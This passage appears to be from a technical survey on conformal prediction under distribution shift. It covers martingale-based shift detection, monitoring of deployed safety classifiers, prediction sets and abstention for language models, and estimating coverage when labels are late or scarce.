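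A poor likelihood-ratio estimate can also cause an alarm, so an alarm does not always mean that the shift is too extreme to correct. In one simulation by Prinster and colleagues, the estimator was logistic regression, which could not separate the old inputs from the new ones because no straight boundary divided them. Coverage rose well above its target and the main martingale raised an alarm. When a neural network estimated the ratio for the same shift, coverage stayed on target and the martingale raised no alarm.

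### Limits of the false-alarm guarantee

Under the null hypothesis, the main martingale should have the same limit on false alarms as an ordinary one. Prinster and colleagues corrected the theory behind this in version 5 of their paper by adding an assumption they call bag sufficiency, which means that each new observation may depend on which values came before it but not on their order. Without this assumption, each p-value can be uniform on its own and still be predictable from earlier ones. In their counterexample with three observations, a bettor who exploits this can expect to gain 8.3% on a bet even though the weights are exactly right. The covariate-shift null satisfies the assumption because it treats observations as independent, so the correction does not affect the experiments.

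The fixed calibration set is a bigger practical limitation. Once adaptation starts, the p-values all share that set, so they are no longer independent. Prinster and colleagues say that their theorem then applies directly only to the first adapted p-value. To extend it to later p-values, an operator would have to draw new calibration data for every observation or assume that the calibration scores match their true distribution exactly. The guarantee also excludes the p-values with θ set to 0, which are deliberately not uniform.

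### Experiments with benign shifts

Prinster and colleagues tested WATCH on the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey, which has 33,005 records and 107 input features. They used a third of the records for training and a third for calibration, then presented 3,000 test cases one at a time. After the 500th case, they oversampled younger and better-educated people, whose costs they expected to be easier to predict.

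Over 200 runs, average coverage stayed at or above the 90% target with or without weighting. The ordinary martingale still raised an alarm, while WATCH narrowed the intervals without raising one. The results were similar when the researchers shifted bike-rental records towards colder, windier days and changed the mix of materials in a superconductor dataset.

These experiments show that weighting can prevent alarms over an improvement, but simpler methods might do so too. Unweighted coverage rose on the medical data, so neither a test for increased miscoverage nor a martingale that bet only on small p-values should have raised an alarm. The researchers compared WATCH only with an ordinary two-sided martingale here. WATCH's clear advantage is its narrower intervals.

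The image experiments with WATCH mixed clean CIFAR-10 photographs with ones brightened at several severities. At severity 1, with more than half the images still clean, the ordinary martingale quickly raised an alarm and WATCH did not. At severity 3, with 40% clean, WATCH's martingale rose but stayed below the alarm threshold. It passed the threshold only at severity 5, with 30% clean.

It is less certain that silence was right at severity 3, because the researchers elsewhere treat the higher severities as harmful. They also mixed corrupted images into WATCH's validation data to improve the weights, which an operator could not do for an unforeseen corruption. Across all corruption types, WATCH raised about a third as many unnecessary alarms as the ordinary martingale. It missed slightly more alarms at severity 1 and slightly fewer at severities 3 and 5.

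Successful adaptation can also conceal a loss of accuracy. Suppose 90% of a forecaster's cases are routine, with errors of standard deviation 1, and 10% are difficult, with errors of standard deviation 2. If the two shares swap, correct weights widen the 90% interval from about 1.8 to 3.2 on either side of the forecast. This keeps coverage at 90%, whereas without weighting it would have dropped to 66%. The main martingale therefore detects nothing, and the table's diagnosis is a correctable covariate shift, but the typical error has risen by about two-thirds. The operator would have to notice the change from the input martingale or the wider intervals.

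### Speed on concept shifts

To create concept shifts, Prinster and colleagues changed the labels by an amount that depended on selected inputs. The change came after 100 observations, and each label arrived immediately after its prediction. The table gives the mean detection delay, in observations, over 200 runs. The miscoverage tests are Podkopaev and Ramdas's risk-tracking methods with a tolerance of zero, applied to the same weighted prediction sets.

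| Dataset | WATCH | Ordinary martingale | Miscoverage test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical expenditure | 115.8 | 114.8 | 536.6 |
| Bike rentals | 190.0 | 192.4 | 602.5 |
| Superconductors | 173.2 | 169.7 | 802.9 |

All three methods had at most a nominal 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm. WATCH was three to five times faster than the miscoverage test, but so was the ordinary martingale, so the speed does not come from adaptation. Both were probably faster because their p-values reflect how large each error is, while the miscoverage test uses only whether the set contained the true value. The miscoverage test also has to allow for uncertainty about the original risk.

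Most of this advantage disappears under a weaker guarantee, which requires an average of at least 20,000 observations before a false alarm. Under that guarantee, WATCH combined with the Shiryaev-Roberts procedure took 102.1, 155.6 and 142.8 observations on the three datasets, and the corresponding miscoverage method took 111.3, 154.3 and 192.9. In a separate comparison, the miscoverage method took 82 to 216 seconds of computing time per run, while WATCH took less than one second.

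WATCH's diagnosis was also correct in the medical-expenditure examples. The input martingale stayed low during the concept shift, and both martingales rose during an extreme covariate shift. The researchers built each shift to fit one row of the table, so these results do not show how often the diagnosis would be right when inputs and labels change together.

### Weights that collapse in safety classifiers

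WATCH depends on usable likelihood-ratio weights, which are hard to obtain for text. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) examines four models that label prompts to a language model as safe or unsafe: a version of DeBERTa, Text-Moderation, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma. Leong tested the alarm and the adaptation separately, so the study does not evaluate a complete monitor like WATCH.

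The alarm used no labels. It measured the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the classifier's latest 100 or 200 scores and a fixed reference sample (the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic). Each stream contained 500 harmless prompts, followed by 300 examples of one of five shifts: paraphrases, a mixture of languages, long texts containing harmful passages, jailbreaks (prompts meant to make a model ignore its rules), or harmful prompts with computer-generated suffixes.

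In 694 of 800 runs (86.8%), the alarm came after the shift and a paired stream without a shift triggered no alarm. The other 106 runs had false alarms, either before the shift or in the paired stream. With the 100-prompt window, the mean delay was 39.7 prompts. For Llama Guard, the mean delay was 93.9 prompts for the mixed-language shift and 27.9 for the suffixes, so one alarm setting may not suit every shift.

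Leong states that these figures measure how well the monitor detects a constructed change in scores, not a loss of accuracy. The shifted prompts were mostly harmful and the reference prompts harmless, so a classifier that recognised every harmful prompt would also have triggered the alarm. In the long-text condition, truncation removed the harmful passage from 200 of the 300 examples, and the monitor still detected the shift. In a separate test with harmless prompts from several sources, including code and creative writing, DeBERTa's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%.

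The adaptation step estimated likelihood ratios from the classifiers' internal representations, which have 768 to 4,096 dimensions. For every classifier except DeBERTa, old and new prompts were perfectly separable, so all 300 calibration examples received the minimum weight of 0.1. Because these weights were equal, the result was almost the same as not weighting at all. The table shows the results for the jailbreak shift, with a 90% coverage target.

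| Classifier | Coverage before shift | After, unweighted | After, weighted | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 91% | 82.5% | 98.5% | 88 |
| Text-Moderation | 88% | 79% | 81% | 300 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 89% | 54% | 56% | 300 |
| ShieldGemma | 91.5% | 69% | 76.5% | 300 |

A low effective sample size usually indicates unreliable weights, but here the maximum value indicated failure. The collapse was silent partly because Leong's implementation gave each new prompt a fixed weight of 1, about 3% of the total. With the maximum permitted weight of 10, a new prompt would have had 25% of the total, and its prediction set would have contained both labels. An operator could also detect the problem by recording how many weights are at the minimum.

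Reducing the representations to 32 dimensions before estimating the weights raised coverage from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. ShieldGemma's 69.0% matches its coverage without weighting, so its gain over the collapsed weights may be only about 13 points rather than 20.5. ShieldGemma's weights collapsed again at 64 dimensions, and both classifiers' weights collapsed at 128.

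Some of the separation is probably due to overfitting. When Leong split Text-Moderation's original data at random, so there was no shift, the classifier that estimated the weights was 94% accurate on its training examples but close to chance on held-out ones. Testing the classifier on held-out inputs is therefore useful before trusting its weights.

There are other reasons to be cautious about the coverage gains. The calibration examples were all harmless and the shifted examples were all harmful, so the shift was not a pure covariate shift and the theory behind weighting does not apply. Leong also did not measure set sizes, which matters because a method with only two labels can reach high coverage by returning both. Leong measured the coverage gain from reducing dimensions only on the jailbreak shift and reports no independent replication.

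### Slow drift and moving baselines

A monitor that recalibrates before it tests can fail to detect a slow, harmful drift if its baseline moves with the data. Suppose a forecaster's errors grow by 2% a month, and the operator recalibrates each month before testing the next month's coverage. Each test would then find miscoverage of about 10.7% instead of 10%, a difference that 1,000 labels could not reliably distinguish from chance. After 35 months the errors would have doubled without any clear monthly warning, and the original intervals would miss 41% of outcomes.

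WATCH is partly protected against this because its weights depend only on inputs and its calibration set stays fixed once adaptation begins. Until then, new labelled examples join the comparison set, as in an ordinary martingale. A slow concept shift that leaves the inputs unchanged would never trigger adaptation, so it could gradually become part of the baseline. Prinster and colleagues tested abrupt changes, so their results do not show how much slow drift WATCH would absorb.

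*Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) addresses this contamination by comparing every new score with a fixed reference sample. Its method, which builds on work by Shaer and colleagues, charges the bettor an amount proportional to her bet to allow for the peculiarities of that sample. She can expect to profit only if the average p-value differs from 0.5 by more than the reference sample's margin of error.

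They also start a new bettor at every observation with a small share of the capital, so one always starts soon after the shift. On simulated data and corrupted ImageNet images, the detection delay hardly depended on when the shift occurred. When the shift came after 4,000 to 8,000 observations, the method detected it two to five times faster than earlier martingales did. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) likewise argues that ordinary conformal martingales are provably suboptimal for detecting changes and can have long delays.

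The fixed reference keeps slow drift from being absorbed into the baseline, but the margin added to the test hides small changes. With 1,000 reference scores and 95% confidence, one standard margin is about 0.043. A shift that moves the average p-value from 0.50 to 0.46 would then be no more likely to trigger an alarm than the permitted false-alarm rate, however long it lasted. Because its scores come from inputs alone, the method, like other label-free monitors, also misses changes in how labels relate to inputs when the distribution of inputs stays the same.

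Direct tests of gradual drift are less common, and the clearest one here does not use conformal prediction. *The Boiling Frog Threshold* (2026) tests agents that have a world model (a learned predictor of what will happen next) and monitors based on its prediction errors. The monitors did not detect artificial drift that oscillated evenly around zero, and some agents failed before any internal alarm. CUSUM raised false alarms in more than 95% of runs without drift. These results show that absorption can happen, but not how often it would happen in a conformal monitor or under natural drift.

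In *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025) study models that update their own parameters from unlabelled inputs. These updates can keep a model useful for longer, but they can also make its accuracy collapse without warning. The monitor applies Podkopaev and Ramdas's alarm rule to the adapted model's average risk, with the original model's risk as a fixed baseline. Many small deteriorations can therefore add up to an alarm, even if no single update looks harmful.

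Schirmer and colleagues estimate a lower bound on current risk from the model's uncertainty, without new labels. If the model was originally uncertain but correct on 7% of cases and is now uncertain on 40%, the estimated error rate is at least 33%, before allowing for sampling error. This bound is valid only if the share of uncertain but correct predictions has risen by no more than the current share of confident errors. They report that the monitor reliably detected excessive risk without false alarms across several datasets and adaptation methods. But if the adapted model becomes confidently wrong, the bound can stay low and the monitor may never raise an alarm.

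## Language-model experiments on answer sets and abstention when prompts change

A language model can answer most questions in many ways, so researchers have developed several forms of conformal prediction for its answers. Operators also face new kinds of change, as users switch subjects or rephrase questions and companies can alter how their models run without telling users.

### What replaces set size and coverage

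Conformal prediction needs the least adaptation for multiple-choice questions. As with image labels, the model gives each option a probability, and a calibrated threshold determines which options to keep in the answer set.

For an open-ended question, the operator can sample several answers, group those that mean the same thing, and score each group, for example by its share of the samples. The prediction set contains the groups whose scores pass the threshold. *ConU* (2024) builds its sets from sampled answers. Some methods also calibrate when to stop sampling, so the number of samples drawn is another sign of uncertainty.

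Claim filtering removes doubtful claims from a long answer so that, in a chosen share of answers, all the remaining claims are correct. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) cites Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) for this approach. Suppose a biography contains five claims with confidence scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.30, and the highest-scoring false claim has a score of 0.60. Removing every claim at or below 0.60 leaves only correct claims, so the biography's calibration score is 0.60. For a 90% target, the threshold is roughly the 90th percentile of such scores over many answers.

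In conformal abstention, the model declines to answer if its confidence in the whole answer is below a threshold. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) uses prediction confidence because, according to the paper, the usual nonconformity scores are unworkable for open-ended answers.

| Method | In place of set size | In place of coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | Options kept | Share of sets that contain the correct option |
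| Sampled answers | Distinct answers kept, or samples drawn | Share of sets that contain an acceptable answer |
| Claim filtering | Share of claims removed | Share of answers whose remaining claims are all correct |
| Abstention | Share of questions left unanswered | Share of given answers that are correct, or share of all questions that get no wrong answer |

One of the two measures for abstention can improve while the other worsens. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions and gets 45 right. On 100 questions from a harder subject, it answers 20 and gets 12 right. The share of all questions it answers wrongly falls from 15% to 8%, but the share of its answers that are correct also falls, from 75% to 60%.

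### Moving to a different subject

Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2023) ran an early test in *Conformal Prediction with Large Language Models for Multi-Choice Question Answering*, using LLaMA-13B on 16 subjects from MMLU, a collection of four-option exam questions. They used LAC with a 90% coverage target. When calibration and test questions came from the same subject, coverage met the target, and the average set ranged from 2.4 options for marketing to 3.7 for formal logic. Sets were generally larger for subjects on which the model was less accurate.

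Calibrating on high-school computer science and testing on business ethics gave coverage of only about 83%. Coverage stayed closer to 90% between related subjects on which the model was about equally accurate, such as anatomy and clinical knowledge. Some of the first pair's 7-point shortfall from 90% may be chance. If both subjects had 100 questions, the minimum in the study, coverage would vary randomly with a standard deviation of about 4 points, and this is one of 240 pairs.

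The results within each subject allow a rough estimate of how set size changed. Business ethics sets averaged 2.8 options at an 80% target and 3.4 at a 90% target, so 83% coverage would correspond to about 3.0 options. High-school computer science sets averaged 3.2. Moving from computer science to business ethics therefore probably made the sets slightly smaller, although coverage fell.

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, repeated the experiment on a larger scale. They tested 16 open models on a version of MMLU with about 10,000 six-option questions across 17 subjects, using all 272 ordered pairs of different subjects. With ordinary split conformal prediction, every model had pairs with coverage well below 90%. For several models, coverage was too low on more than half of the pairs.

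Lin and colleagues' remedy is a form of weighted conformal prediction. They convert each question into 384 numbers that represent its meaning and use a classifier to estimate the likelihood ratios from those numbers. They replace each new question's weight with the largest weight in the calibration set, to keep new questions with very large weights from getting answer sets that contain every option.

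The weighted method increased median coverage for every model and helped most where the original coverage was worst. It also produced moderately larger sets than the unweighted method on the same questions. The sets grew because the threshold was higher, so this result does not show that set size would have risen with the threshold unchanged. Lin and colleagues also caution that larger sets under severe shift do not show that the model itself has become reliable.

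They prove that the share of total weight placed on an infinite score lies between 1/(m+1) and 1/(√m+1), where m is the effective sample size. With a 90% target, every set contains all the options if m is below 9, and the weights alone cannot force this if m is at least 81. But if the classifier gives every calibration question the same tiny weight, as happened with some safety classifiers, the substitute weight is equally tiny, so the method gives the same sets as ordinary conformal prediction, with no sign that the weighting has failed.

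Some shifts change only the mix of questions. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) calibrates LLaMA-3-8B on 819 trivia questions and 819 school mathematics problems, then varies their proportions in the test data. Average set size and coverage can both change with these proportions, even if neither kind of question becomes harder.

### The layerwise method

Wang, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, looked for a better score inside the model. A language model processes text through a series of layers, and each layer's internal state can be converted into probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word). For each sampled answer, they compute

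information at a layer = average surprise without the question − average surprise with the question

where the surprise of a token is −log of its probability. A positive value means that seeing the question made the answer more predictable at that layer. The method adds these values over all layers and rescales the totals for each question so that its highest-scoring sample gets 1 and its lowest gets 0. It then averages the results over samples that give the same answer and combines this average equally with the answer's share of the samples.

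Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia and answers Canberra in seven of ten samples and Sydney in three. If the rescaled information averages 0.8 for Canberra and 0.3 for Sydney, their final scores are 0.75 and 0.30. A threshold of 0.4 would keep only Canberra.

The researchers calibrated on one subject of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options, and tested on another. They drew 50 samples per question and compared their method with SConU-Pro, an earlier method based on the model's outputs.

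| Model | Miscoverage, SConU-Pro | Miscoverage, layerwise | Set size, SConU-Pro | Set size, layerwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 15.3% | 12.8% | 2.31 | 1.91 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 14.5% | 12.0% | 2.18 | 1.82 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 13.6% | 11.0% | 2.03 | 1.68 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 14.0% | 11.4% | 2.10 | 1.74 |
| Vicuna-13B | 14.8% | 12.3% | 2.24 | 1.87 |

The layerwise sets were smaller and missed the correct answer less often for every model, which suggests that the score ranks correct answers higher. The gain was smaller when the subject did not change. On MedMCQA, a set of medical questions, miscoverage fell by only about 0.6 points. Wang and colleagues do not claim that their score restores the conformal guarantee under shift.

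Within each method, the models with smaller sets also missed less often. *Conformal Sets in Multiple-Choice Question Answering under Black-Box Settings* (2025) similarly found that stronger models needed smaller sets to reach the same coverage. Set size therefore seems useful for comparing models on the same questions, but these comparisons provide little evidence about whether it can detect a change in the questions given to one model.

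The rescaling step could also hide a shift from an operator. If a new kind of prompt reduced the information for all ten samples by the same amount, or halved it for all of them, the rescaled values would stay the same, and so would the prediction set unless the answers' shares of the samples changed. An operator using this method should probably record the information values before rescaling.

### Changes to the model's settings

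Coverage can also fall when the questions and the trained model stay the same. Doula and Mühlhäuser studied two settings that a company might change to save memory or adjust a service. Quantization stores a model's numbers at lower precision, and temperature controls how strongly its probabilities favour the most likely tokens.

They tested eight small language models under twelve combinations of these settings, using LAC with a 90% target. The table shows results for deployment with 4-bit quantization and a temperature of 0.5, averaged over the eight models. The "matched" columns use a threshold calibrated under the same settings. The "mismatched" columns show the average result across thresholds from the other eleven combinations.

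| Dataset | Test questions | Coverage, matched | Coverage, mismatched | Set size, matched | Set size, mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 8,000 | 90.2% | 63.9% | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 6,000 | 91.2% | 82.7% | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| DBpedia-14 (topic labels) | 50,000 | 90.1% | 86.3% | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| MobileActions (phone commands) | 5,000 | 90.1% | 89.7% | 1.05 | 1.02 |

On MMLU-Pro, the wrong threshold removed about three options from the average set and 26 points of coverage.

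Lowering the temperature can shrink a prediction set even when the model and its ranking of the options stay the same. As a simplified example, suppose a model gives three one-token options probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at a temperature of 1, and the calibrated threshold keeps options with a probability of at least 0.25. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them to 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. The second option is now below the threshold, so it drops out of the set.

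Mismatch consistently had the largest effect at low temperatures, but the effect varied between models. On DBpedia-14, Qwen2.5-7B's coverage rose from 90.8% to 94.6% with mismatched thresholds, while Gemma-2-2B's fell from 90.2% to 79.9%. These averages do not isolate the effect of quantization, because nine of the eleven mismatched combinations also used a different temperature.

Doula and Mühlhäuser also tested a method that uses set sizes to infer the current settings. For each question, it computes the set size under each of the twelve thresholds and gives these sizes to a classifier, which narrows down the possible settings. It then applies the highest threshold among the remaining settings. On MMLU-Pro, coverage was above 95% for every model, but the average set grew to 8.6 options, partly because the method reserves half its error allowance for misidentifying the settings.

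An operator who controls the settings can recalibrate after each change. Someone who uses another company's model may not learn of a change, but can periodically rerun a fixed collection of labelled questions. Because the questions stay the same, any change in set size beyond the usual variation between runs would have to come from the model or its settings. The user could also check against the labels whether coverage had changed.

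### Rewording the same questions

Xin, Qiang and colleagues isolated the effect of wording in *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2026). They sampled 10,000 questions from each of seven multiple-choice collections, including two on medicine, and gave every question six options. They then left the questions unchanged, reworded all of them, or reworded only the test questions, keeping the correct answers the same.

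Existing scores for conformal prediction are reportedly sensitive to rewording, which can make prediction sets larger. Two versions of a question can also get different sets even when overall coverage holds. An increase in set size might therefore reflect only a change in how prompts are worded, perhaps because a new app adds its own instructions to each one.

One method trains a small neural network to predict answers from the language model's internal states. It generates several paraphrases of each question and combines the network's scores across them. Coverage generally stayed near its target, even when only the test questions were reworded. The answer sets were as little as a quarter to a half the size of those based on the model's raw probabilities. Most of this reduction came from the trained network, while the paraphrases mainly made the sets more stable.

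The guarantee for rewording only the test questions requires that paraphrasing an already reworded question produces the same range of wordings as paraphrasing the original. This condition could fail if, for example, users write in slang and the paraphrasing model keeps some of it. Xin and colleagues also use total variation distance to bound the change in coverage when the condition holds only approximately.

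For monitoring, combining scores across paraphrases should reduce false alarms caused by changes in wording. But it adds the extra step of generating paraphrases, and the main version of the method requires access to the model's internal states.

### Confident errors

Set size does not indicate an error when the set contains only a wrong answer in which the model has high confidence, as with any overconfident classifier. Abstention fails in the same way if the wrong answer's confidence passes the threshold.

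*Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) measures how often this happens without any shift. Across two models, Qwen and Jais, overall coverage was within 0.6 points of its target in all 24 settings. At a 90% target, however, only 83.8% of Qwen's single-option sets were correct in English and 70.8% in Arabic. Temperature scaling raised these figures to 86.7% and 78.1%.

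Overall coverage held because larger sets made up for these errors. Even after scaling, Qwen returned every option for 25% of English questions and 40% of Arabic ones, and such sets always contain the correct answer. A clinician who trusted only single-option answers would therefore be relying on cases where coverage was below target. The English and Arabic questions came from different collections, so language alone may not explain the gap.

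With LLaMA-13B, Kumar and colleagues found that single-option sets were correct close to 90% of the time on most subjects, so confident errors do not always have such a large effect.

Abstention methods also let errors through. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* reports an average conditional correctness of 75.0% over six datasets, higher than that of the methods it compares against. If this is the share of the model's answers that were correct, a quarter of the answers that passed the threshold were wrong. The abstention rate would rise after a shift only if the new questions lowered the model's confidence.

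Sampling answers repeatedly does not solve this problem when the model keeps making the same mistake. In *ConU*, LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct's answer sets for TriviaQA questions contained 1.03 answers on average, so if none were empty, at most about 3% contained more than one answer. A shift that replaced correct answers with equally consistent wrong ones would leave this average almost unchanged.

### Open answers and hidden scores

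A multiple-choice set can always reach full coverage by including every option, but a set of sampled answers can't always do so because the model may never produce a correct one. Wang and colleagues show that this creates a minimum error rate, roughly the share of calibration questions for which no sampled answer is acceptable. They keep those questions in the calibration set because removing them would make the remaining questions unrepresentative.

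The lowest possible error rate for sampled answer sets can rise sharply when the subject changes. Suppose each of ten independent samples has a 20% chance of being correct. All ten will be wrong on about 11% of questions. If the chance falls to 10%, all ten will be wrong on about 35%, so no threshold can give more than about 65% coverage. The number of distinct answers might rise if the model makes many different mistakes, or fall if most samples repeat the same one.

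Measuring coverage on open questions is also difficult, because it requires deciding whether an answer means the same as the reference answer. Wang and colleagues use a measure of sentence similarity, with another language model as an optional judge. A change of prompt can affect this judgement as well as the answer. If new instructions lead the model to reply in full sentences instead of single names, the similarity measure may reject some correct replies, and measured coverage would drop even though the answers were as good as before. Checking a sample by hand before and after the change would help to show whether a drop came from worse answers or from the similarity measure.

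Many commercial interfaces do not give users the model's probabilities, and even more withhold the internal states that the layerwise method requires. *API Is Enough* (2024) adapts conformal prediction to models whose probabilities are hidden. The frequency of each answer among repeated samples can substitute for its probability, but it is imprecise when there are few samples. With ten samples, an answer that the model gives half the time will usually appear between two and eight times. The set for a single question can therefore change between runs even if the prompt and the model stay the same, so average set size is better to monitor, as it is for images.

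An online method can also adjust its abstention threshold using feedback on whether its answers were right. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) tests this with models including GPT-5.4 and LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, on streams of 30,000 questions that switch once between two trivia collections or alternate between them. A rise in the abstention rate could come from the new questions or from the method's response to earlier errors, as with interval width under adaptive conformal inference. If the operator gets no feedback on withheld answers, a higher abstention rate also leaves fewer labelled cases for measuring accuracy.

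## Estimating coverage when labels are late, few or missing

An operator who promptly receives labels for a random sample of cases can measure coverage directly. If true coverage is 90%, the share of 400 new labels that fall inside their prediction sets has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1/400) = 0.015, or 1.5 percentage points. Measured coverage of 85% or lower would occur by chance in about one sample in a thousand. If the operator investigates whenever measured coverage is below 87%, about 2% of samples will trigger an investigation when true coverage is still 90%, and about 85% will when it has fallen to 85%. With 100 labels, the standard error doubles to 3 points, and a measured 85% is no longer unusual.

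### Late labels and selective labels

When labels arrive late, a coverage estimate describes earlier inputs, not current ones. Suppose biopsy results take 60 days and a clinic measures coverage over 30 days of labelled cases. Its latest figure is based on patients it saw 60 to 90 days ago. If coverage drops suddenly today, the figure will not start to fall for 60 days and will not show the whole drop for 90. If coverage instead falls steadily by one percentage point a month, the figure will stay about 2.5 points too high, however many labels the clinic collects.

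Selective labelling causes a different error, because the cases that get labels differ from those that don't. Suppose the clinic orders biopsies for 25% of its patients, mostly doubtful cases, and its prediction sets cover 78% of these patients and 94% of the others. Overall coverage is 90%, but the clinic measures 78%. If this error were constant, the clinic could still monitor coverage by looking for changes from 78%, but the error can change. If coverage among the other patients falls to 84%, overall coverage drops to 82.5% while the measured figure stays at 78%. If doctors start ordering biopsies for more routine cases, the measured figure rises even though the model is no better.

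If the doctors' choices depend only on recorded information, the clinic can estimate each patient's chance of a biopsy and weight each labelled case by the inverse of that chance. This weighting does not work for kinds of patients who never have biopsies. Labelling a small random sample is more dependable where possible. Without either remedy, the clinic can conclude from the biopsied quarter only that overall coverage is between 19.5% and 94.5%.

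### Adding model-made labels to a few true ones

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a few true labels with many that a model produces. The labelling model can be a stronger model or the monitored model itself. At each step, the method computes

estimated risk = B + η(A − C)

where B is the average loss on the labelled inputs according to their true labels, C is the average loss on the same inputs according to model-made labels, and A is the average loss on the unlabelled inputs according to model-made labels. The factor η sets how much the model-made labels count.

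Suppose the loss is miscoverage and η is 1. The prediction sets miss 18% of the true labels in the labelled sample. Measured against the model-made labels, they miss 12% in that sample and 14% among the unlabelled inputs. The labelled sample therefore seems slightly easier than the unlabelled inputs, and the estimated miscoverage rises by the 2-point difference, from 18% to 20%.

If the labelled inputs are a random sample, A and C have the same expected value, so the estimate is unbiased even when the model-made labels are poor. Good ones reduce its variance. With the best η, the paper's formulas imply that n true labels and N unlabelled inputs are worth about

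n / (1 − ρ²N/(N+n))

true labels, where ρ is the correlation between the loss according to true labels and the loss according to model-made ones. With 15 unlabelled inputs per true label, 100 true labels are worth about 250 if ρ is 0.8, but only about 109 if ρ is 0.3. If η stays at 1 when ρ is 0.3, they are worth about 68 (assuming the two losses are equally variable), so bad model-made labels can do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues therefore estimate the best η from recent data.

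The alarm rule is the same as for risk tracking with full labels, so the probability of ever raising a false alarm is again at most the sum of the error probabilities of its two bounds. This guarantee requires no assumptions about the labelling model, but η may depend only on past data.

The true labels must also come from the same period as the unlabelled inputs, so an operator whose labels are 60 days late can estimate the risk as it was 60 days ago. The operator can instead apply an old correction (B − C) to today's model-made labels, but this assumes the labelling model's errors have not changed.

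In the experiments, each step supplied one true label and 15 unlabelled inputs, so the number of steps before an alarm equals the number of true labels used. The image classifier received gradually noisier inputs, and the language model received harder questions from step 200 onwards.

| Monitored model | Source of model-made labels | Alarm with true labels only | Alarm with both |
|---|---|---|---|
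| Image classifier, error rate | Larger network | about step 800 | about step 760 |
| Image classifier, squared loss | The classifier itself | about step 790 | about step 760 |
| Language model | Another language model | about step 530 | about step 500 |

The method therefore saved 30 to 40 true labels, or 4–6%. In the first experiment, the true risk passed the tolerated level at step 600, so the method cut the detection delay from about 200 steps to 160, a reduction of about 20%. A label-free monitor from Schirmer and colleagues' work on test-time adaptation did not raise an alarm in that experiment.

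Better labelling models led to earlier alarms. On the language-model task, the average alarm came at step 509 with the weakest labelling model and at step 450 with GPT-4.1. With η fixed at 1, the alarm with the weakest model came at step 528, hardly earlier than with true labels alone.

The savings are small partly because the combined estimate can range from −η to 1+η, while an ordinary loss lies between 0 and 1. The confidence bound has to allow for this wider range, so Zhang and colleagues find that their method is faster only when it reduces variance enough to make up for the wider range. They also accepted a total false-alarm probability of up to 25%, which is high for a working system. They tested error rates and squared loss but not miscoverage, although the same theory applies to it.

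### How many labels each class needs

About 400 labels are enough to estimate overall coverage however many classes there are, but setting a reliable threshold for every class takes far more. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, show that with K classes and a fixed confidence level, the total number of labels must grow in proportion to

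K · log K / ε²

where ε is the largest acceptable error in any class's threshold. Halving the error therefore requires four times as many labels. The upper bound comes from a procedure that chooses a cautious threshold from each class's labelled scores. It assumes that scores are not too sparse near the correct threshold.

Han and colleagues prove the lower bound using a deliberately difficult case. They group the classes into pairs, and the two classes in each pair have slightly different score distributions. Only labels from the new distribution can show which class has which. Getting every threshold right requires determining this for every pair. With n labels in a pair, the chance of a mistake shrinks no faster than exp(−Cε²n), where C is a constant. There are about K/2 pairs, so each needs a number of labels proportional to log K/ε² to make a mistake in any pair unlikely. The proof covers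 procedures that fix the number of labels per class in advance, and it leaves open whether choosing these numbers adaptively would reduce the total.

The procedure needs a minimum number of labels per class to set a finite threshold. For 60 classes, 90% coverage and 95% confidence that every class reaches it, the minimum is 74 labels per class, or 4,440 in total. If a class has fewer, the procedure includes it in every prediction set. On a dataset of 60 human actions, prediction sets calibrated with 79 labels per class were 4.4 times as large as those from ordinary per-class calibration, which lacks the joint guarantee. With 149 labels per class, they were 2.25 times as large.

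Rare classes raise the number of labels needed if the labels come from an ordinary stream of cases. With 345 classes, the procedure needs 91 labels per class. When the most common class was ten times as frequent as the rarest, a stream of 345 × 91 labels still left 59% of the thresholds infinite on average. These figures are for calibration, and an operator who only wants to know whether some class has become much worse might need fewer labels.

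### Two worlds with the same inputs

Without any labels, no method can estimate coverage under every possible shift. The lender whose applicants stay the same while their outcomes reverse is an extreme example. In a milder one, 20% of a hospital's new scans come from a portable machine, and the model's prediction sets for these scans never include pneumonia. If none of these patients has pneumonia, the sets cover all of them and overall coverage is 90%. If half of them have it, overall coverage is 80%. The scans are identical in both cases, so any estimate based on the scans alone, however many are collected, must be the same in both and wrong in at least one.

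The hospital could add pneumonia to the set for every portable scan. This would raise coverage to 90% in the second world, but in the first it would add 0.2 labels to the average set for no benefit. Han and colleagues prove a general version of this for coverage within each class. Any rule that works without labels and meets the target in both worlds must produce larger sets than necessary in one of them.

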